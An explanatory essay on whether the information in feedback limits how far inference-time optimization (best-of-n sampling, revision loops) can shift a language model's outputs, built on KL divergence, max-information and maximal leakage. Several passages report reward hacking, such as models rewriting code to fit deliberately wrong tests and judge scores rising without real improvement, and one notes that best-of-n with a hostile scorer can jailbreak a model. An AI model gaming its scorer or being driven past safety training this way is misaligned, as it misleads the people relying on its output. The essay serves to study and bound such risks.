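# Can the information in feedback limit optimization at inference time?

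## Optimization without training, and why one would want to limit it

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Training sets the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output. The weights usually stay fixed after release, but users can still push the output toward a goal by using more computation on each request. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) calls this test-time scaling. It is also called inference-time optimization, because running a trained model is known as inference.

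### Selecting and revising

The simplest method is best-of-n. The model writes n drafts for the same request, something scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. OpenAI tried this with WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web. In a post on the mathematics of the method, it reports that keeping the best of 64 answers beat a version trained further by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Human raters found even the best of four a significant improvement. More drafts make a good one more likely, but as Niu and colleagues point out, the gain depends on a selector that can recognize it.

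The other method is revision, in which the model writes a draft, receives feedback, and writes again with both in its context (the text it reads before writing). In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model drafted an output, criticized it and rewrote it, without any training. Across seven tasks, the rewritten outputs did about 20 percentage points better on average than one-step outputs. Feedback can also come from outside the model. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the loop of proposal, feedback and revision the dominant way people now use AI agents. Their experiments compare a bare pass/fail verdict, the raw output of a checker (error traces, failed tests, missed items on a marking scheme) and a written critique from a language model.

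Feedback of this kind can improve performance a great deal. Yen and colleagues tested models on 28 tasks that required reasoning in specialist domains, and no model solved more than about 14% through independent attempts. With critiques between attempts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 50% within five tries. The sample is small, but the weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the context.

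Suppose a job applicant asks a model for a cover letter, runs it through an automatic grader like those an employer might use for screening, and has the model revise it until the grade is high. The *base model* is the model before any selection or feedback, and the *prior* is its output probabilities, here over all the letters it might write. The *scorer* is the grader, though a test suite, another model or a person could also fill that role. The *proxy score* is the grade. The *true quality* is what the employer wanted the grade to measure, such as how well the letter shows the applicant's fitness for the job.

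In the early rounds, the mark and the letter's quality probably rise together, as the typos go and the relevant experience moves to the top. Once these easy improvements run out, if the grader happens to favour phrases copied from the job advertisement, later rounds will fill the letter with them, and the mark will keep rising while the letter gets no better, or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this *overoptimization*, which means raising the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. The overoptimized letter would earn a high mark from the same grader again tomorrow, but that mark no longer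 tracks the letter's quality.

Some graders have such quirks. In an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés, summarized by the University of Maryland (2026), language models rated résumés they had generated above equally good ones written by people or by competing models. An applicant who happens to use the employer's screening model therefore gets a higher rating without having a better résumé. People also adjust. *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026) reports research from the Norwegian business school NHH in which many employers no longer trusted the letter as a basis for choosing candidates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

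Best-of-n has the same problem, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring draft of a hundred is probably good, but the scorer has probably also overrated it, and the overrating can grow with the number of drafts. The problem also occurs in revision. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a judge model's scores for revised essays rose while human ratings did not. It persists in the latest models, which often changed their code to fit the deliberately wrong test cases that *COBALT* (2026) gave them as feedback.

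### Measuring drift

The information in feedback can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. Each bit halves the possibilities, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. The more probable a message was, the less information it carries. This amount, called the message's *surprisal*, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its predicted probability. If 99% of a model's drafts pass a test, the verdict "pass" carries about 0.014 bits and "fail" about 6.6, for an average of 0.08 bits per verdict. A *nat* is the equivalent unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

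*Drift* is the change in the probabilities of outputs that selection or feedback causes, measured against a stated starting distribution. For a single output or event, the natural measure is the *probability ratio*, how many times likelier it has become. To get one number for the whole distribution, take the logarithm of each output's ratio and average over the new distribution. The result is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. With P for the starting distribution and Q for the new one,

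$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose the base model can write only two cover letters, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a gushing one with probability 0.1. The grader prefers the gushing one, and after the loop each letter has probability 0.5.

| Letter | Before (P) | After (Q) | Ratio Q/P | log₂ of ratio | Q × log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
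| Gushing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.16 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.74 bits, or 0.51 nats. The largest probability ratio is 5, or 2.32 bits. If the loop produced only gushing letters, both measures would be log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. This is an instance of a general rule in OpenAI's post that drawing outputs until one falls in a chosen set produces a KL divergence equal to the negative log of the set's original probability. Accepting only a kind of letter that originally had a probability of one in a thousand therefore produces a divergence of about ten bits.

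KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes its value (here to 0.53 bits). A more serious problem is that it is an average, so it can hide large changes in the probability of rare events. Suppose the second letter is an outright fabrication with a prior probability of one in a million, and the loop raises that to one in a thousand. The fabrication is now a thousand times as likely, an increase of about ten bits on a log scale, but the KL divergence is less than a hundredth of a bit. The largest probability ratio is a stricter measure, because its logarithm is never below the KL divergence and can be far above it. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that very small but well-aimed changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

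### The penalty that training uses

The idea of a budget comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy, with all the hazards of the cover-letter grader. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained on a modified reward:

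$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here r is the reward model's score for output y on prompt x, ρ is the starting model, and π is the model in training. The fraction is the probability ratio from before. An output that has become a thousand times more likely loses β times 6.9 (the natural logarithm of a thousand) from its score. The average deduction over π's outputs is β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

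Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for the penalty term. It preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the raters did not assess because they judged only style. In one test, the reward came from a classifier that measured how positive a passage sounded. The model trained without the penalty produced the same continuation for three different passages from novels, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this model's output 99.97% positive.

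The coefficient β sets the trade-off between score and drift, but holding it constant does not determine the total drift. Runs with identical settings sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some runs, the team therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it, raising β by up to 2% per step when drift exceeded the target and lowering it when drift fell short. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. At 10 nats, the log-ratio averages ten, so a typical output has become roughly 22,000 times likelier than it was.

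Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence as a resource to spend. OpenAI found that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include a KL penalty.

It is less clear how much protection the penalty gives. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, true quality depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, includes it, while some recent work regards it as needlessly conservative for long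 chains of reasoning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more critical, calling the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a bad proxy can do by limiting movement, without improving the proxy.

A deployed model that revises in context has no KL penalty to limit its drift. The usual training-time measurement would not detect this drift, because it compares two sets of weights on the same text. Here there is only one set, so the result is exactly zero however strange the outputs become. The drift is the difference between what the model writes given the request alone and what it writes given the request plus a history of drafts and comments. In best-of-n sampling, n alone sets an upper bound on the KL divergence by a simple formula, and Khalaf and colleagues show how to tune n when the true quality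 of some outputs is known. An operator running a revision loop has cruder controls: the number of rounds, the number of candidates per round, and how much the scorer may report. All three can be counted, and it would be convenient if limiting them could replace the missing penalty.

### The question

For a fixed base model and request, let P be the distribution of outputs without information from the scorer, and let Q be the distribution of final outputs after a loop with a given number of rounds and candidates. The *feedback transcript* is everything the scorer or environment reports during the loop, in order, and we measure its information in bits. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit and a mark from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3, while a paragraph of criticism can carry far more. Is there a limit on how far Q can drift from P, in KL divergence or in the largest probability ratio, that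 depends only on the number of bits, rounds and candidates and holds for every model and scorer?

The answer depends on what "without information from the scorer" means. P could be the distribution of first drafts, or the distribution of final drafts from a *blind run*, which is the same loop with the real feedback replaced by a random guess at it. The two differ if revising changes the output even when no outside information arrives, which needs to be tested by experiment. Someone worried about overoptimization will also want to know whether a limit on drift, if one exists, protects true quality.

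One view is that the number of bits of feedback limits how far the output can drift, because the scorer can influence the output only through the transcript, and a short transcript can distinguish only a few cases. Similarly, a choice among eight fixed candidates conveys at most three bits, by a lemma in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

The opposing view is that a few bits can have an unlimited effect, because the size of a message doesn't limit the size of the change it causes. The same paper notes that a little selection information can accompany a large difference in score.

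On the remaining view, the scorer's errors matter more than the amount of drift, because limiting how much a model changes does not limit the direction of the change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about the training penalty.

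## The view that feedback bits cap the drift

This view rests on the observation that a model would respond to made-up feedback just as it does to real feedback if the two happened to be identical. If only a few feedback transcripts are possible, a random one will often match the real one, so a loop that runs on made-up feedback must sometimes do whatever the real loop does.

### The guessing argument

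Suppose the cover-letter grader returns only "pass" or "fail", and the model revises the letter after each of ten verdicts. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible feedback transcripts. The risk is that the final letter claims a degree the applicant does not have.

The blind run replaces the grader's verdicts with ten coin tosses. For the comparison, the model uses the same random numbers in both runs, so it writes the same draft whenever it has the same context. If the grader's verdicts are partly random, its random numbers are fixed too. The cap then follows in four steps.

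1. Both runs start with the same first draft, because no feedback has arrived yet.
2. If the first toss matches the grader's verdict, the model has the same context in both runs and writes the same second draft. This continues for as long as the tosses match the verdicts.
3. The tosses are independent of everything in the real run, so all ten match with probability 1/1,024, whatever the verdicts are.
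4. When all ten match, the blind run ends with exactly the letter that the real run produced. The blind run therefore produces a false degree at least 1/1,024 as often as the real run does.

With b bits of feedback, meaning at most 2ᵇ possible transcripts, the same steps give for any event E

$$P_{\text{real}}(E)\;\le\;2^{b}\,P_{\text{blind}}(E).$$

Producing a particular letter is one such event, so no letter can become more than 2ᵇ times as likely as in the blind run. The KL divergence from the blind run is therefore also at most b bits. The proof does not depend on the model's ability or the grader's quality. A more capable model makes better use of ten verdicts, but it would make equally good use of ten guesses that happened to match them.

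No smaller cap holds in general. Suppose the grader passes any letter that contains one particular phrase from a list of 1,024. The model can put half the list into its first draft, use the verdict to rule out half the phrases, and repeat. After ten verdicts only one phrase is left, and the model can write a letter around it. In the blind run the same procedure ends at the right phrase one time in 1,024, so feedback makes finding it 1,024 times as likely, which is the most the cap allows.

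### Adding up the rounds

In the halving search, each draft depends on the verdicts before it, so the model could submit 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different drafts across all possible histories. The grader still reveals at most ten bits, because any single run contains only ten verdicts, and the guess has to match only those.

The number of possible messages can differ between rounds. If the grader can send m₁ different messages in the first round, m₂ in the second and so on, a random guess matches all the messages it sends with probability 1/(m₁ × m₂ × …), so the total number of bits is the sum of the bits from each round. Five rounds that each return a pass/fail verdict and a separate mark from 1 to 10 allow 20⁵ = 3.2 million transcripts, or 21.6 bits. A score between 0 and 1 with six decimal places can carry almost 20 bits in one round.

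The count has to include every route by which the scorer can affect the final output. Suppose the applicant keeps the best of five drafts. If the marks used to choose it are already in the transcript, the choice adds nothing, because anyone with the transcript could make it. If the marks are not in the transcript, the choice adds up to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Best-of-n is a single choice of this kind among n drafts. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) gives rules for this count in systems that build a prompt by repeatedly testing it on data. Choosing one of M templates adds at most log M, and a series of edits adds the sum of the information each edit reveals beyond the earlier ones. Evaluating the finished prompt on fresh data adds nothing, provided nobody uses the result to change the prompt.

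### Predictable feedback

Counting verdicts often overstates the information in them. Suppose a coding agent revises its program until the tests pass and then stops. With at most ten verdicts, this loop has eleven possible transcripts, because the first pass comes in one of the ten rounds or never. A guesser who picks a transcript at random is right one time in eleven. The cap is therefore a factor of 11, or about 3.5 bits, instead of the factor of 1,024 that comes from counting each verdict as one bit.

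Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, count transcripts this way for AI agents that do machine-learning research. Their agent submits one trained model after another and learns only whether each beats the best so far on a validation set (data held back for comparing models). The agent may make up to 50 submissions but must stop at the seventh improvement, and the first submission always counts as an improvement. This leaves about 14 million possible transcripts, or 24 bits, whereas 50 unrestricted yes/no answers could carry 50 bits.

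A guesser can also take advantage of some verdicts being more likely than others. If 99% of drafts pass, it should guess "pass" with probability 0.99 in each round, and it will match a run of ten real passes 90% of the time. For outcomes reached through such a run, the cap is a factor of only 1/0.90, or 0.15 bits. If the real transcript contains one fail at a particular round, the chance of a match drops to 0.9% and the cap rises to 6.8 bits. In general, the factor is one over the probability that the guesser gave to the real transcript, so the cap in bits is the transcript's surprisal. The guesser may read the drafts before predicting each verdict, because the two runs contain the same drafts until the first mismatch.

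This makes a large difference for written comments. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), counting the possible strings gives a 50-token comment up to 830 bits. But most of those strings are gibberish, and a language model as the guesser would give a sensible comment a far higher probability than one in 2⁸³⁰. Bertran and colleagues suggest the same refinement for their own bound on short prompts, though they leave open how to construct a suitable predictor. Even at two bits per token, the comment would still count as 100 bits.

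The discount is available only when the feedback turns out as predicted. For any threshold s, the real loop satisfies

$$P_{\text{real}}(E)\;\le\;2^{s}\,P_{\text{blind}}(E)+P_{\text{real}}(\text{surprisal}>s).$$

In the example with 99% passes, a threshold of 6.8 bits allows one fail. The last term is then the chance of two or more fails in ten verdicts, which is about 0.4%. A rare bad event could happen only in those runs, for example if the model invents a degree only after two rejections. If the event has a blind probability of one in a million under either way of guessing, coin tosses give a better guarantee (0.1%) than the informed guesser does (0.4%), even though the feedback was highly predictable.

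### Average caps and maximum caps

The ten verdicts in that example have an average surprisal of 0.8 bits. This caps the KL divergence between the real and the blind outputs, but not the largest probability ratio.

Another average cap treats the scorer as unknown. Suppose an employer uses one of several graders, with known probabilities. The *mutual information* between the grader and the final letter is the number of bits that the letter reveals, on average, about which grader was in use. The letter cannot reveal more than the model had learned by the time it wrote it. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source:

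$$I(\text{scorer};\text{output})\;\le\;I(\text{scorer};\text{transcript})\;\le\;b.$$

The transcript in this formula has to include the model's drafts. Suppose the grader prefers one of two closing lines, each with probability one half, and the model tries one of them at random. The grader's reply alone gives no information about which line the grader prefers, because "right" and "wrong" are equally likely whichever line that is, but the draft and the reply together identify it. If the transcript contained only the replies, its mutual information with the grader would be zero, even though the final letter could reveal the preference exactly. For a similar reason, Li and Long require the transcript to contain everything needed to replay the result, including random seeds.

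The mutual information between scorer and output also measures drift. It equals the average, over graders, of the KL divergence of the letters written for that grader from the letters written for a grader picked at random.

For rare events, an average cap is much weaker than a maximum cap. Suppose again that an event has a blind probability of one in a million. If its probability can rise by a factor of at most e, it stays at or below about 2.7 in a million. The logarithm of that factor is 1 nat, but an average cap of the same size, a KL divergence of 1 nat, allows the event to happen about 9.5% of the time. This is the result of moving 9.5% of the probability onto the event and scaling everything else down evenly. The event becomes 95,000 times likelier, which contributes 0.095 × ln 95,000, or about 1.09 nats. The other outcomes become slightly less likely, which contributes about −0.09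 nats, for a total of about 1 nat.

The table shows how high the probability of a one-in-a-million event can go under each kind of cap.

| Size of the cap | As a cap on the largest ratio | As a cap on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
| 1 nat (1.44 bits) | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 55% |
| 10 nats (14.4 bits) | 2.2% | 76% |
| 20 bits | no limit | no limit |

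Ten bits of feedback therefore guarantee something useful about such an event if the figure comes from counting transcripts, but very little if it is an average. At 20 bits, even the count gives no guarantee, because 2²⁰ is more than a million. A KL budget of 10 nats, the larger of Ziegler and colleagues' two training targets, does almost nothing to keep a one-in-a-million output rare.

The gap between the two caps also affects how well feedback can guide a model to a good output. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) describes human feedback as a channel with two stages, in which people form judgments from their values and then express those judgments as ratings or comments. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot carry more information about the values than the narrower stage allows. Cao combines this limit with Fano's inequality, which converts limited information into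 a minimum error rate. If there are 1,024 equally likely targets and the feedback carries 3 bits on average, the model must miss the target at least 60% of the time.

If the feedback can take only eight values, which is also 3 bits, the guessing argument gives a much higher minimum error rate. A blind guess is right one time in 1,024, so with eight possible messages the model can be right at most eight times in 1,024, and it must be wrong more than 99% of the time. The minimum is lower when only the average is limited to 3 bits, because an average can be spread unevenly. A rater who dictates the complete answer 30% of the time and otherwise says nothing supplies about 3 bits on average, and the model is right about 30% of the time.

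### The same cap in data analysis

Statisticians worked out much of this theory for a different problem. An analyst who repeatedly chooses the next test in light of earlier results may eventually find a pattern that exists in the dataset but not in the population it came from. Here the dataset corresponds to the scorer, the analyst to the model, and the answers the analyst receives to the feedback transcript. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). Any conclusion fixed in advance is unlikely to fit a random dataset by accident, and they asked when this remains true of a conclusion the analyst chose after seeing the data.

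*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows one way that limiting feedback can limit misleading conclusions. If each fixed transcript would lead to a misleading conclusion on at most a fraction β of datasets, the probability of a misleading conclusion is at most β times the number of possible transcripts. This probability stays low when β is small and the analyst receives few bits, because few bits allow few transcripts. The proof adds up the failure probabilities for all the transcripts, which is essentially the guessing argument without the need to guess a transcript. It makes no assumption about how the data arose. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) extends the method to datasets whose entries depend on one another.

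The same paper by Dwork and colleagues introduces *max-information*, which compares the real pairing of dataset and result with an independent pairing, in which the result comes from a separate dataset drawn in the same way. Max-information is the smallest k for which no pair of dataset and result is more than 2ᵏ times likelier in the real pairing. The approximate version allows a small exception:

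$$P_{\text{real}}(E)\;\le\;2^{k}\,P_{\text{independent}}(E)+\beta.$$

Two properties make max-information suitable for a feedback loop. Over several rounds, the values of k and the exceptions β each add up, even when each analysis depends on earlier results. Later processing of a result also cannot increase its max-information, so the cap covers whatever the analyst or the model does with the feedback.

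Theorem 17 in the paper shows that if an algorithm has N possible results, its β-approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β). In the proof, a result is exceptional if some dataset makes it at least N/β times as likely as it is on average. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an exceptional result has an average probability of at most β/N. There are at most N such results, so together they have a probability of at most β. Every other result is less than N/β times as likely on any dataset as it is on average.

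The theorem gives a weaker bound than the guessing argument. With 1,024 possible transcripts and an allowed exception β of one in a thousand, it gives 20 bits instead of 10. For an event with an independent probability of one in a million, even the best choice of β caps the probability at about 6.4%, compared with 0.1% from direct counting. Dwork and colleagues note that the theorem gives a slightly weaker result than their simple count. This is because the theorem compares the real run with an independent rerun. The rerun seldom produces a transcript that is rare to begin with, so a real run with that transcript can look extremely unlikely when judged against the rerun. The guessing argument avoids this problem because a coin-toss guesser gives every transcript the same chance.

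Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, avoid the exception term with another measure. *Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a message can improve someone's chance of correctly guessing anything about its source. To calculate it, take for each possible message y the highest probability that any source x gives it, and add these up:

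$$\mathcal{L}=\log_2\sum_{y}\max_{x}P(y\mid x).$$

If each source always sends the same message, the sum is just the number of messages that can occur. If the messages are noisy, the sum is smaller. In one of their examples, a channel transmits a single bit but loses it half the time. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so a verdict that arrives half the time can make an event at most 1.5 times as likely, rather than twice as likely.

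The formula also gives the best guessing strategy, which is to pick each message with probability proportional to the highest probability any source gives it. This strategy achieves the factor above, and no other has a lower worst case. Leakage adds up over adaptive rounds, as max-information does, and is never less than the mutual information. It also handles rare messages better than max-information. Esposito and colleagues show that when a yes/no message has a rare answer, its approximate max-information can be arbitrarily large, while its leakage is at most one bit. A follow-up, *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage (2019)*, stresses that the guarantee holds however an algorithm's output is later processed.

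### The choice of starting distribution

All these caps compare the real loop with some kind of blind one. The applicant may care more about how the final letter differs from the first draft, and a count of feedback bits does not limit that difference. A model that has to revise a letter ten times may make it longer, more formal or more boastful regardless of the verdicts it receives. Those changes would also appear in the blind run, so they do not count as drift caused by the feedback.

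A system can move a long way from its starting point during training on zero bits of feedback. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a language model practised arithmetic problems while coin tosses decided which of its answers earned a reward. The paper proves that these rewards carried no information about which answers were correct, because with the same random draws, swapping the answer checker for any other would leave every training step unchanged. Yet in four of eight runs from one version of the model, accuracy rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and for some other versions accuracy fell on average. These runs changed the model's weights, so they are not evidence of how far a revision loop drifts by itself.

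Control theory uses a similar baseline, called open-loop control, in which a controller acts without taking measurements. A heater on a timer is open-loop, while a thermostat measures the temperature and responds. A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* limits how much measurements can help a controller reduce a system's entropy, or disorder. The reduction can exceed that of the best open-loop controller by at most the amount of information the controller gathers. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states this limit per bit, with each bit gathered allowing at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Neither result limits how much an open-loop controller can reduce entropy.

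A blind run can use coin tosses, informed guesses or feedback from an unrelated scorer, and each gives a valid cap relative to a different distribution. Coin tosses are reasonable for pass/fail verdicts. For written comments, uniformly random tokens would be gibberish, and how far a letter has drifted from the model's response to gibberish is not very informative. Plausible comments from a language model with no access to the grader would be better.

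Bertran and colleagues warn that their guarantee could fail if the agent memorized validation data during its original training, because it would then have information that they did not count. The inequality between a real and a blind loop still holds when both use the same model, because the model has memorized the same data in both. But a model that has already learned which phrases the grader scores highly can use them without feedback. This raises the blind probability of a bad letter, and therefore the cap.

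To use the cap, an operator therefore has to know how often the bad event happens in the blind run. Running the loop many times with made-up feedback estimates this rate, but poorly for rare events. If 1,000 blind runs contain no false degree, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and nine bits of feedback would then raise the cap above 100%. To keep the cap below 1% after ten verdicts, at the same confidence, the operator would need about 300,000 blind runs with no false degree.

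## Best-of-n sampling, where the cap can be calculated

The blind version of best-of-n sampling keeps one of the n drafts at random, which is the same as drawing a single draft from the base model. The blind run therefore does not have to be estimated. The cap limits drift from the base model itself, and the KL divergence can be calculated from n.

### The formula

Each draft has a percentile v, the probability that a fresh draft from the base model would score no higher. We assume for now that no two drafts are identical and no two scores tie. The best of n drafts falls below percentile v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ. The derivative of vⁿ, nvⁿ⁻¹, is the probability ratio for a draft at percentile v. With n = 4, a draft at the top becomes four times as likely and a draft at the median half as likely. The ratio passes 1 at about the 63rd percentile.

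The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio over the winning drafts:

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv \;=\; \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The average would be ln n if every winner came from the very top. Most winners fall slightly short of that, and the second term is the average shortfall, which is always less than one nat.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | log₂ n (bits) |
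|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 10.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats, so drift by this method soon becomes expensive.

### Choosing among finished drafts

The last column of the table is the log of the largest possible probability ratio, since nvⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n. This limit holds for any way of choosing, even if the scorer is designed to pick out false degrees. The final letter can claim a false degree only if at least one of the n drafts does, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draft.

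The limit is useful only while n times the original probability stays small. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-n with a hostile scorer can be used to jailbreak a model, or get past its safety training. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, an attacker who draws 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

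The detail of the scores doesn't matter either. If the scorer gives each of 64 drafts a mark with six decimal places, the marks could hold nearly 1,280 bits between them, but the user keeps one draft, and which of 64 it was takes only six bits to specify. The lemma in *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes this precise. Let V be the scorer, C the collection of N candidates, K the position of the chosen one and C_K the chosen candidate itself. Then

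$$I(V;C_K\mid C)\;\le\;I(V;K\mid C)\;\le\;H(K\mid C)\;\le\;\log_2 N.$$

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, the average surprisal. The first step holds because the candidates and the position determine the winner, so the winner reveals no more about the scorer than the position does. The second holds because a message cannot convey more information than it contains, and the third because a position with N possible values contains at most log₂ N bits.

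If the candidates already contain information about the scorer, that information has to be added to the total. The cap also assumes that the scores are used only to choose a candidate. A model that reads all 64 scores before writing a 65th draft could receive far more than six bits.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

OpenAI's post on best-of-n gives the formula for distributions in which no single output has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every output they can write has a positive probability, but much of the later literature treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound, and that the true KL divergence can be far below it.

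Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n drafts are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better output rises from 1/2 toward 1, so it can never more than double. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

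The derivation fails here because it assumed that every draft is different. An output with probability p covers a range of percentiles of width p, and drawing it a second time adds nothing. Its new probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a draft scores no higher than this output and G is the probability that a draft scores strictly lower. The output therefore has a single ratio of new to old probability, which is the average of the ratios across its range. Beirami and colleagues prove the bound by showing that this averaging can lower the KL divergence but not raise it.

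*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound in a different way. The proof starts with n random waiting times drawn from an exponential distribution. The KL divergence between the distribution of the longest and that of a single waiting time is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. An order-preserving conversion can turn waiting times into scores from any distribution, and by the data-processing inequality, it cannot increase the KL divergence. Unlike the first proof, this one allows different outputs to have the same score. Its condition for equality is that each output has its own score and no single score has positive probability.

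The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. The most likely complete text of a cover letter might have a probability below one in a billion, in which case the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula can be much less accurate for short factual answers. With Google's Gemma 2 model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already well above the true value at around 20 drafts.

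If the highest-scoring output has probability ε, the true KL divergence levels off at ln(1/ε) once n is much larger than 1/ε. For a top answer with a probability of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, whereas the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000. The divergence can also level off temporarily. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence soon settles near 1.4 nats, as best-of-n finds the best of the four common outputs. It rises again at around 10,000 drafts, because the rare output begins to appear.

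Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate that uses the base model's probability for the winning draft, which the operator can usually read off. If ε is that probability, the estimate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\ln n+(n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second half covers the case in which the top output appears among the n drafts, and the first half uses the continuous calculation for the remaining cases. If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output of all, the expression is a proven upper bound. An operator usually does not know which output that is, so the winner of the current batch has to stand in for it. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the result is still an upper bound on average. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases agreed with it. In the two-output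 example the estimate is close to the truth:

| Drafts (n) | Formula (nats) | Estimate (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The estimate never exceeds the formula, so there is little reason to prefer the formula when the model's probabilities are available. But the estimate can vary a lot between batches if a rare high-scoring output appears in only some of them.

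Overstating the drift is harmless for someone who wants a guarantee. But it made published comparisons that used the formula slightly unfair to best-of-n, which achieved its gains with less drift than they reported.

### Why nats from different methods are not equivalent

For best-of-n, the average and maximum measures of drift nearly agree. Mroueh shows this with the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. At order 1 it is the KL divergence. Higher orders depend more on the outputs whose probability has risen most, and in the limit the measure is the log of the largest probability ratio. For best-of-n,

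$$D_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\frac{n^{\alpha}}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

With 64 drafts, this gives 3.17 nats as α approaches 1, 3.47 at α = 2, 3.90 at α = 10 and 4.16 as α goes to infinity, so the values for all orders above 1 lie within one nat of each other. Mroueh's paper and its later version, Mroueh and Nitsure's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, both show that Rényi divergence can bound the rise in score more tightly when more is known about how often extreme scores occur.

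Best-of-64 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 64 in a million. Another method with the same KL divergence of 3.17 nats could raise it to about 27%.

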